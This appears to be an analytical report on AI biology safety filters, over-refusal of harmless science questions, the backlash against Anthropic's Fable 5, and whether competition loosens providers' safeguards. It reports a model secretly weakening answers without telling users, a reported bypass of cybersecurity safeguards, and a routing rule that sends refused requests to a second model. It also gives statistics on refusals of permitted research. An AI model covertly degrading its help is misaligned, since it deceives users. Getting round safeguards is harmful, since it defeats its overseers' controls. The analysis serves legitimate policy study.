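One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about infrared spectroscopy. A blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8.

The test shows how the filter behaved at one time, and Anthropic could change it at any point. Fifteen questions are also too few to rank the subjects. Even if the filter blocked biology and virology equally often, a gap as wide as 15 to 11 would appear by chance about one time in ten. Exam questions also differ from research. But the overall result is consistent with Anthropic's own account of a filter that blocked almost all biology, and the test provides a rough figure for chemistry, where such figures are rare.

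### The restriction that users could not see

The angriest objections in launch week concerned a different safeguard. The system card disclosed that Fable 5 would, without telling the user, weaken its answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. According to Claburn, the methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

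Goldman collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the company would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would concentrate power without slowing anything down.

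Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, linked the hidden restriction to the biology filter. He mocked a model that would refuse to work on cancer and then become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* repeated his complaint to readers in the drug industry, alongside Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Most of those readers could not yet use the model for drug design.

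Anthropic ended the secrecy by the end of the day after the launch. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for gaps, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

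Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but that the secrecy was a serious mistake, and he noted that the company had fixed it within 48 hours.

The hidden restriction is better evidence than the biology filter that complaints can change a provider's policy, because Anthropic had announced no plan to make the restriction visible. Anthropic then disclosed the restriction but kept it, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version. Visibility also affects selection, because a researcher who gets a refusal knows to try another system, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may blame the problem itself and stay.

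### The suspension

The complaints had barely three days to take effect before Anthropic disabled Fable 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The stated reason was cybersecurity rather than biology. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that it could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including GPT-5.5.

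Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*, the model came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

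The suspension makes it very hard to compare use of the model before and after the complaints. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of the 59 days between its launch and the August update, so a fall in use during June would not be evidence that the biology block drove users away. Anthropic also included the model in most subscription plans at launch, but after its return capped use at half the weekly allowance and charged extra from 8 July. Subscribers who left that month could have done so because of the cost.

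Scientists complained that Anthropic's safeguards were too strict, but the government ordered the model withdrawn because it thought one of them was too weak. These opposing pressures gave Anthropic good reason to loosen any filter slowly.

### How the August update worked

Complaints resumed when the model returned in July. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology filter, which it had built over several weeks:

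1. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content, while letting through more harmless requests.

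Anthropic explains the result with a diagram that arranges requests in a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The filter is meant to block everything at the harmful end and the dual-use requests next to it. It also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, because it cannot always tell them from dual-use ones. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology. The August update made it much narrower.

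A provider can narrow the margin in two ways. It can train a filter that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones, which Anthropic says it did. Such a filter needs less margin for the same protection. Or the provider can make its existing filter less sensitive and accept that more of the dangerous requests will get through.

Everyday users gained the most. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It promised a verification programme for users in those fields.

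How much these researchers lost depends on how much better the blocked model was than its replacement. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports results on a test of AI agents doing scientific research. Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored 24.7%, a gap within the margin of error. Opus 5 completed the biology tasks that Fable 5's filter flagged, so the scores don't fully separate the two models, but they suggest that some scientists lost little in August. Fable 5.1, released in September with the same restriction on research biology, scored 52.6%. As the restricted models improve, researchers can lose more by being switched to a fallback, even if the filter doesn't change.

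### Did Anthropic correct errors or relax the restriction?

The August update does not clearly count as either correcting unintended blocks or relaxing a deliberate restriction, because Anthropic had blocked the safety margin on purpose while believing that most of it was harmless. The update's effect on population-level restraint depends on whether more dangerous requests now get through.

The 85% figure cannot settle this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives 10,000 biology requests and 10 of them are dangerous. Two very different updates would produce the same headline:

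| | At launch | Better filter | Less sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| All requests blocked | 9,010 | 1,360 | 1,355 |
| Reduction since launch | | 85% | 85% |

The less sensitive filter misses half the dangerous requests, but they are so rare that the total hardly changes. To tell the two apart, someone would have to run the old and new filters on the same set of dangerous requests, including disguised ones. Anthropic says it checked this but gives no rate for either filter.

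Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap. The June filter ran on Anthropic's servers, so nobody else can test it now, and the 120 exam questions contain nothing dangerous. Even ordinary testing was awkward. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8.

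Anthropic has also described the 85% in two ways. In August, it said all biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by 85% in its own tests. In September, it said the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Assuming nothing else changed, the two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from such requests. If half did, an 85% cut in them would have reduced the total by only 42.5%.

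If the August description is right and the new filter stops every dual-use request that the old one did, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were on requests that Anthropic did not class as dangerous. That would be a very high error rate, though the company had knowingly accepted it.

Anthropic's cybersecurity filter shows how a relaxation can look like a correction. In September, the company said the filter produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities. The 60% figure therefore combines a change in what Anthropic permits with improvements in accuracy. Anthropic announced no comparable change for biology, and it says that life sciences research still goes to its Opus models. The available evidence thus favours correction over relaxation in biology, although nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

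### Did the complaints cause the change?

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to reduce false positives. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune on launch day that it was already working to improve the safeguards. Some version of the August update would therefore have come even without complaints.

Complaints may still have affected how soon it came and what it covered. But complaints can have this effect even if no one threatens to switch providers. A report that the filter fires on "hello" helps engineers find where it fails, which would be useful even to a provider with no competitors. Anthropic asked users for such feedback, and it keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days partly to identify false positives.

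The selection argument holds only if Anthropic feared losing customers. The company hinted at this in September, when it presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. It published no figures on cancellations or on biology work that had moved to other systems. Claburn quotes the founder of Abliteration.ai, which helps people remove models' safeguards, who said Anthropic was "making a big bet on their brand". He expected users to lose patience eventually, though his business depends on that happening.

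Who benefited in August is also ambiguous evidence of Anthropic's motive. People with everyday health and school questions are the most numerous customers and pose the least risk, so a company worried about revenue would have helped them first, and so would one worried only about accuracy. Professional biologists had the strongest reason to take their work to another system, but they were still waiting. If fear of losing them had driven the update, Anthropic would probably have started with their requests.

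## Do researchers move to systems that refuse less?

A biologist whose request is refused can complain, take the task to another system, or switch providers permanently. The evidence is strong for complaints, moderate for diverted tasks and weak for permanent switching. Public complaints are common, as the launch of Fable 5 showed, but people can complain without moving their work. A few researchers have described diverting a task, and the tools for doing so are cheap and popular. The evidence on permanent switching is indirect and comes mostly from ordinary chat rather than scientific use.

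### Taking a blocked question elsewhere

In September 2026, Constantinides and Quick showed that it takes little to divert a question. Their saponin prompt came from clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample. In it, they asked how saponin acts on human cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty solution. They sent the prompt to six models through OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one account, and ran three of the six at two levels of reasoning effort. The percentages are Quick's grades.

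| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 75%, $0.61, 19 minutes | 85%, $0.99, 27 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60%, $0.04, 4 minutes | 85%, $0.05, 3 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 70%, $0.30, 9 minutes | 75%, $0.36, 5 minutes |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70%, $0.07, 14 minutes | Setting not available |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75%, $2.15, 7 minutes | Not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused, $0.02 | Not run |

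The first four models are open-weight. Two of them, run at maximum effort, beat Opus 5, but Opus 5 ran only at high effort, where it tied with Kimi K3 for the best grade. DeepSeek gained 25 points from one setting to the other, more than the gap between any two models at the same setting. The comparison used one prompt and one judge, and each grade is based on a single answer, so it supports only the modest claim that a researcher whom Opus 5.5 refused could get an answer of roughly Opus 5's standard within half an hour, for less than a dollar.

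Researchers may also move because of price. DeepSeek's better answer cost about a fortieth as much as Opus 5's, so a researcher might have preferred it even without a refusal.

Constantinides and Quick were still using Anthropic's models. They decided to run the comparison while discussing Opus 5's answer to the question, and they recommend a backup only for the tasks that Claude refuses. They complain partly that refusals are unpredictable. In a single week, an Opus model refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a stretch of DNA of a fixed length) but discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A researcher who cannot predict refusals has a reason to keep an alternative ready, even if refusals are rare.

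The researcher on the Lassa fever project in Nigeria did move work to DeepSeek. The researcher wanted to use the genetic variety of local Lassa strains to choose vaccine targets, and gave the task to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. DeepSeek helped the researcher design epitopes, the fragments of a virus that the immune system recognises. The next step is to mount them on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and test them as a vaccine.

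This is one person's account, and the design has not yet had a laboratory test. The researcher seems to have tried the three systems alongside each other and does not describe giving up one that the laboratory had relied on. The whole project went to a permissive system, but the other providers may not have lost a customer.

Other scientists keep using systems that refuse some of their requests. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists about the research workbench that Anthropic announced in June 2026. Claude had refused some prompts about herpesviruses and brain tumours from the team of one of them, Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco. He found the safeguards too stifling for work he considered unrelated to biosecurity. Even so, all three said they would keep using the tool. Anthropic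 had given two of them early access, so they are not typical customers, and their stated plans are weaker evidence than records of actual use.

### Why builders of agents have more reason to switch

A person in a chat can reword a refused question or skip it, while a refusal in an agent pipeline ends the run. Stopping a larger job does more damage. Weidener and colleagues cite an automated laboratory, directed by GPT-5, that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing proteins by 40%. People did little beyond preparing and supplying materials. In a laboratory like that, a refusal during the night could leave the equipment idle until somebody noticed.

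The number of steps matters too. If each of 20 steps independently has a 3% chance of refusal, the chance that at least one step fails is:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

About 46% of runs would stop early, even though the system refuses only 3% of requests. But real refusals are correlated, which lowers the figure. Suppose that 10% of projects are sensitive and have a 30% chance of refusal at every step, while the rest have none. The average is still 3% per step, but only about 10% of runs stop early. These are nearly all of the runs on sensitive projects. Most builders would therefore be unaffected, but a few would have a very strong reason to switch.

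Those builders can choose a different model from the start. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, gave models a protein-design job with one planning task and eight practical ones, such as finding a protein's structure, generating variants with specialised software and picking the most promising. In the 2025 abstract of ABLE, three of the six models tested refused every task. In the 2026 version, seven of 15 models did, all of them from Anthropic or OpenAI.

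Providers have good reason to block this task for general users, because it involves redesigning a protein from a virus that infects people so that the virus becomes more harmful. ABLE is relevant to selection because legitimate protein designers use the same software, sometimes on proteins from the same kinds of virus. If they expect similar refusals, they have eight models left to choose from.

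Of those eight, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest overall, and the four open-weight models did worse on most tasks. A builder could therefore have avoided the refusals by moving to Google or using an older Anthropic model, but neither choice would have produced a reliable pipeline. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole job by multiplying the success rates for the eight practical tasks, which gives Gemini 3 Pro about a 3% chance of a flawless run. Newer models are probably better, but for the models in this test, ordinary mistakes would spoil far more runs than a 3% chance of refusal at each step.

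Automatic rerouting lets a builder keep the preferred model and still get past its refusals. According to Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, OpenRouter lets developers name backup models and set the circumstances for using them. A builder can write a similar rule for refusals:

1. The software sends each step to the preferred model.
2. It checks whether the response is a refusal, because Anthropic's service does not report one as an error.
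3. If the model refused, the software sends the same step to a second provider's model and continues the job with that answer.

If the second model also refuses 3% of steps, independently of the first, both refuse the same step 0.09% of the time, and the share of 20-step runs that stop early falls from 46% to about 2%. The drop is smaller if both models tend to refuse the same steps.

Once the rule is in place, selection happens without further human decisions. Each time the first model refuses, the second gets more use, and the researcher who started the job may never learn that it happened. The first provider loses about 3% of the builder's traffic, which it might not notice, but that 3% contains all the work it refused. The rule also applies to correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, so the pipeline refuses a request only when both models do.

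A provider can keep this work by using its own fallback, as Anthropic does with Opus 5. This fails if the fallback also refuses or the builder has not switched it on.

### How users react to refusals

Most measurements of users' reactions come from general chat. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two models side by side. Visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and they learn the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). A model's reputation therefore should not affect the vote.

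Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. A trained classifier sorted the responses by whether they refused and why:

| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
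| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Users chose an ethical refusal over an ordinary answer only 4% of the time. Answers that included an ethical caveat but still did the task performed as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that users object to the missing help more than to the warning. Users were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was clearly about something sensitive, such as illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to their request.

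Voting for an answer takes much less effort than switching systems, because the visitor already has both answers on the screen. To switch, a biologist who gets a refusal has to find another system and decide whether to trust it.

Controlled experiments also find that people dislike refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated correct answers, wrong answers and, in most groups, refusals. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent.

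The refusals in that experiment were about missing or conflicting information, not safety. A scientist planning an experiment also has more to lose from a wrong answer than a study volunteer does.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to isolating the effect of a refusal. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. Kireyev searched chat logs for near-identical prompts that the same model had refused in some cases and answered in others, and compared how often the user sent another message. He also adjusted statistically for differences in the prompts' content and risk. Because each comparison stays within one model, differences in price and general quality between models cannot explain the result.

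Kireyev obtained reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and chat log. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The effect also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points in general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample of riskier prompts.

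Comparing refused conversations with answered ones can greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. Users of an older model, Koala-13B, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Kireyev's adjustment reduced the gap to about 3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The gap shrank because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. Angry posts about blocked biology questions can mislead in the same way, since some of the people who cancel after a refusal would have cancelled anyway.

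Some users respond to a refusal by repeating or escalating the request. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of non-empty follow-up messages did this. Users who persist in this way stay on the same system, though the safeguard may have been meant to discourage such persistence.

### What usage data reveal about switching

Kireyev's method separates the effect of refusals from the effects of price and quality, but it measures whether a chat continues, not whether the user changes provider. A user who stops replying may have opened a rival system, come back the next day or lost interest. Kireyev points out that comparing providers would not isolate the effect of refusals, because their models also differ in ability, style, speed and cost. The data also come from general conversations with older models.

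Usage data record which models people choose, but not why. *State of AI* (2026) studies how use varies by task, region and price, using OpenRouter records covering 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Token counts alone don't show whether a biologist switched models because of a refusal or to save money.

These records can still show whether people treat models as interchangeable. Fradkin studied OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and found that users of four popular apps, two for programming and two for chat, divided their work among several models. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it mainly replaced the previous Claude Sonnet, and use of rival models did not obviously change.

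Demand for Claude also held up against strong competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more use on OpenRouter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less ($1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9%, compared with 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning). Fradkin suggests that benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or that Claude's brand and fit with coding tools may keep users loyal. If users stay when a rival is cheaper and scores higher, an occasional refusal may not make them leave either.

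Individual accounts seem to concentrate their work even more. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the most-used model on an OpenRouter account handles about 79% of its tokens on average. The remaining tokens could come from an occasional backup or from a model the user abandoned early on. The figure covers an account's whole history, so it doesn't show which.

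Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, model how refusals affect market shares. They use votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate which models people would choose for safe and for risky prompts, given how often each model refuses. They conclude that strict moderation by proprietary companies lets weaker open-source models compete for the risky prompts. Proprietary models still keep larger market shares because their answers are better. One would expect this pattern if people took some tasks to other models but kept using proprietary ones for the rest. However, the shares are estimated from users' votes, not purchase records.

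A routing service could extend Kireyev's method to get better evidence. Because it handles each account's requests to many providers, it could, with users' consent, compare accounts that a model refused with accounts that got an answer to a nearly identical biology prompt. Following both groups for several months would show whether refusals led people to move only single tasks elsewhere or the rest of their work as well.

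### What keeps researchers with a strict provider

Better performance is the clearest reason for researchers to stay with a system that refuses some requests. Francis uses Claude Science to search obscure databases and suggest the next steps in an analysis. He told Mackenzie that its suggestions very often include the three he has in mind and a couple he had not considered. A scientist who gets that much help may tolerate a few blocked prompts.

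Institutions can make it harder for researchers to switch systems. A hospital laboratory may need approval before it sends patient data to a new company, and a university that already pays for one system may be reluctant to buy another. A researcher can open an OpenRouter account in minutes, but may not have permission to use it for anything confidential.

Data protection does not always favour the strict provider. A laboratory with enough computing power can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data elsewhere. Proprietary providers can offer part of this benefit. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne whom Mackenzie interviewed, said that Claude Science appeared to run more of its analysis on the user's device than ordinary Claude did.

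Scientists could also stay with a system they trust because they doubt the answers of an unfamiliar one. Refusals do not appear to build that trust. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants did not think a system that sometimes refused gave more accurate answers than one that never refused.

Finally, most researchers have only a small share of their work blocked, and a backup lets them move that share and nothing else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory gives an AI system 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $10 when completed. A permissive alternative would complete all of them, but slightly less well. Using both systems costs an extra $200 a month in fees and staff time. The table gives the monthly value of each choice, with the best one in bold:

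| Laboratory | Tasks refused | Loss per task with the alternative | Stay | Add a backup | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | $1.00 | $9,700 | **$9,770** | $9,000 |
| B | 90% | $1.00 | $1,000 | $8,900 | **$9,000** |
| C | 3% | $0.10 | $9,700 | $9,797 | **$9,900** |

Laboratory A keeps its present system and adds a backup, because switching would worsen its results on the 970 tasks that the system handles well. Laboratory B switches, because its present system handles only 100 tasks well, too few to justify the cost of a second system. Its position resembles that of the enzyme engineers in RefusalBench, whose harmless requests the Claude models refused 84% of the time.

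Laboratory C gets no more refusals than A, but it leaves because the alternative is almost as good. Without refusals it would have stayed, since its current system would be worth $10,000 a month and the alternative $9,900. As the gap in quality narrows, even a low refusal rate can be enough to lose a customer.

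## Do providers loosen their safeguards when they compete?

A provider that loses work because its system refuses too much can win some of it back by refusing less. If most providers did so, even researchers who never switch would be using systems that refuse less. Tests repeated during 2026 do not show a general decline in refusals. Some models became more willing to answer dangerous questions after their release, one became much less willing, and the newer models of the largest American companies refuse far more than their older ones. Competition has had a clearer effect on written promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do.

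### Four models tested twice

The best evidence comes from running BioTIER twice. This benchmark scores how well models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested one leading model from each of four companies in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and scoring.

| Model | Provider | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
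|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| **Plain average** | | 72% | 72% |

Three of the four models changed substantially in a few weeks, but the changes cancelled out. The lowest score in the group rose by about seven points because Gemini had started so low. No model's score on harmless prompts changed by more than about two points.

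The usage-weighted refusal rate may still have fallen. For example, if GPT-5.5 received twice as many biology questions as each of the other three models, the rate would have dropped from 71% to 68%. Nobody has published the usage figures needed to calculate the actual rate.

If providers were losing customers because of refusals, the strictest provider would have the most to gain from loosening its safeguards, and no provider would have much reason to tighten them. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 did become less strict, but Claude Opus 4.8, the strictest of the four, did not change, and Gemini became stricter.

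In May, all of Gemini's refusals appeared in the model's own answers, but by July almost all were blocks from a separate filter. Marshall and colleagues infer that Google had added a filter or tightened an existing one. They cite Gemini's steady score on harmless prompts as evidence that a system can become safer without becoming less useful.

That conclusion is a little too generous. A rise of 28 points means Gemini refused about 111 more of the 398 dangerous prompts. These prompts include the middle tier, which Marshall and colleagues would open to verified researchers. A virologist who lost help with work in that tier would have a new reason to leave Gemini, even though the added refusals would count as an improvement on the benchmark.

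For the two falls, the question is instead whom the looser safeguards could have pleased. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 already answered nearly all the harmless questions in May, so their providers had little to gain among users with ordinary questions. Researchers doing dual-use work were the customers most likely to notice the changes. However, the changes were spread broadly across the dangerous topics, including those in the top tier, so they do not look like a concession aimed at scientists.

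### Further changes in the autumn

SecureBio now repeats the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between 6 October and early November. Most scores were flat, and the exceptions were Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate on dangerous prompts stayed near 99%. The number of harmless prompts it refused fell from about 90 to about 62. Only 60 of the harmless prompts are close to dangerous subjects, so at least 30 of the October refusals must have concerned ordinary biology.

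Outsiders could not make this comparison when Anthropic updated Fable 5's filter in August. For Opus 5.5, the comparison suggests that the filter is more precise rather than less sensitive, at least on these prompts. But BioTIER does not test attempts to trick the model, so Opus 5.5 could have become easier to trick without any change in its score.

Even after the update, Opus 5.5 refused 43% of the harmless prompts, while the highest rate among the 52 models in the original study was 24%. Competition had not made Anthropic's newest Opus model permissive. People using Anthropic's own apps may have been less inconvenienced than the score suggests, because flagged questions there go to Opus 5.

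Grok 4.7 changed in the direction the selection argument predicts. Its refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, and its score on harmless prompts, already about 97%, rose slightly. As with Opus 5.5, the change came from blocks applied outside the model.

Grok 4.20 had shown a similar decline between May and July. Even after its own decline, Grok 4.7 refused about as many dangerous prompts as Grok 4.20 had in May and clearly more than Grok 4.20 had in July. xAI's safeguards therefore weakened between tests of the same model but were stronger in the newer model than in the older one. Seeing both trends requires testing each model again after launch and comparing it with other models.

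### Newer models compared with older ones

Differences between generations are much larger than most of these changes within a model. The table gives the share of dangerous prompts refused in the original BioTIER tests of April and May 2026.

| Family | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.5 series: about 9–12% | 3 series: about 45–54% |
| GPT | GPT-4 series: about 11–26% | GPT-5 series: about 47–73% |
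| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4: 28% | Sonnet 4.6: 96% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became more restrained even though they were competing with one another throughout this period. The most likely reason is that their models became more dangerous. A model that knows too little to help with a weapon needs few safeguards. Anthropic, for example, concentrates its strongest protections in its most capable models, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41% of the dangerous prompts.

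OpenAI's safety policy similarly requires the company to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level for biology, which resembles Anthropic's lower threshold. A higher refusal rate may therefore only offset the extra danger of a more capable model, leaving the public no safer.

The rise also appears to have stopped at OpenAI. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the dangerous prompts and GPT-5.4 refused 73.3%, but GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% in May and 52.3% in July. Mistral, a French company, never had a comparable rise. All three of its models in the study refused between 9% and 10% of them.

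These comparisons are also weakened because Marshall and colleagues tested the older models in 2026, when their providers might already have changed the filters around them. GPT-4's score from that year therefore does not show how it behaved when it was OpenAI's best model.

### Why the tests cannot identify a cause

SecureBio can often tell whether a block came from the model or from a filter, but it cannot see why a company changed either one. A provider might loosen a filter to please customers, correct errors, or respond to new evidence about what is dangerous. Retraining can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

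The number of cases is also small. Among the July retests, two of the three models that changed became more permissive. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least two of three would become more permissive half the time. Adding Grok 4.7 makes it three of four, but two of those come from the same company, and SecureBio drew attention to Grok 4.7 because it had changed.

A better test would need many more models and the date of each change. If competition drives loosening, refusal rates should tend to fall soon after a capable and more permissive rival appears, and fall most at providers whose customers can most easily leave. Every provider in the study already faces competition, so the study has no comparison group without it. SecureBio's regular tracking could eventually supply the dates, but they would still have to be matched with customer data.

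Companies sometimes state their reasons, however, and two of them have named their rivals.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for handling models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, includes a section called "Marginal risk". It covers the case in which another leading developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area if it meets these conditions:

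1. It rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a system.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It says it attaches the fourth condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

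Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements, and asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, for comment. The statement comes from OpenAI's launch post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which then lists much the same conditions.

The clause applies only if the rival's model is highly capable, so a weak model that answers everything would not trigger it. OpenAI also may not make its safeguards weaker than the rival's. If every company adopted the same clause, they could all loosen their safeguards towards the level of the least protected capable system, but none could go below it.

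That still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If a capable rival refused 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle lower its own rate from 70% to 20% and remain more protective. The second condition would then have to prevent the change, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had risen "meaningfully".

A rival could also influence OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI formally using the clause. Before each covered release, an internal group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge that judgement publicly.

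GPT-5.5's lower refusal rate in July is not evidence that OpenAI used it. The framework requires OpenAI to minimise the risk sufficiently but sets no minimum refusal rate. GPT-5.5 could therefore answer more of BioTIER's questions while OpenAI still considered its safeguards adequate.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 2 appears to be the latest published version, so the future of the clause is uncertain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately covers the company's legal duties, which OpenAI cannot waive by changing its own policy.

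Anthropic dropped a broader promise when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The first version, from 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections that each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

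Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It then sets out a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work and a system of risk reports, and provides for outside review. An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argues that a company that paused AI development alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the company's policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The careful developers could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made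 little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the change as a move away from being tied to the mast. The new policy replaces a fixed trigger with more freedom for Anthropic to choose its response. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

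The argument is strongest if Anthropic's rivals would carry on anyway and if its presence among the leaders makes the others safer. But each rival can reason the same way about Anthropic. A promise that weakens under competition also protects the public least when competition is fiercest, which is when the public would most want protection.

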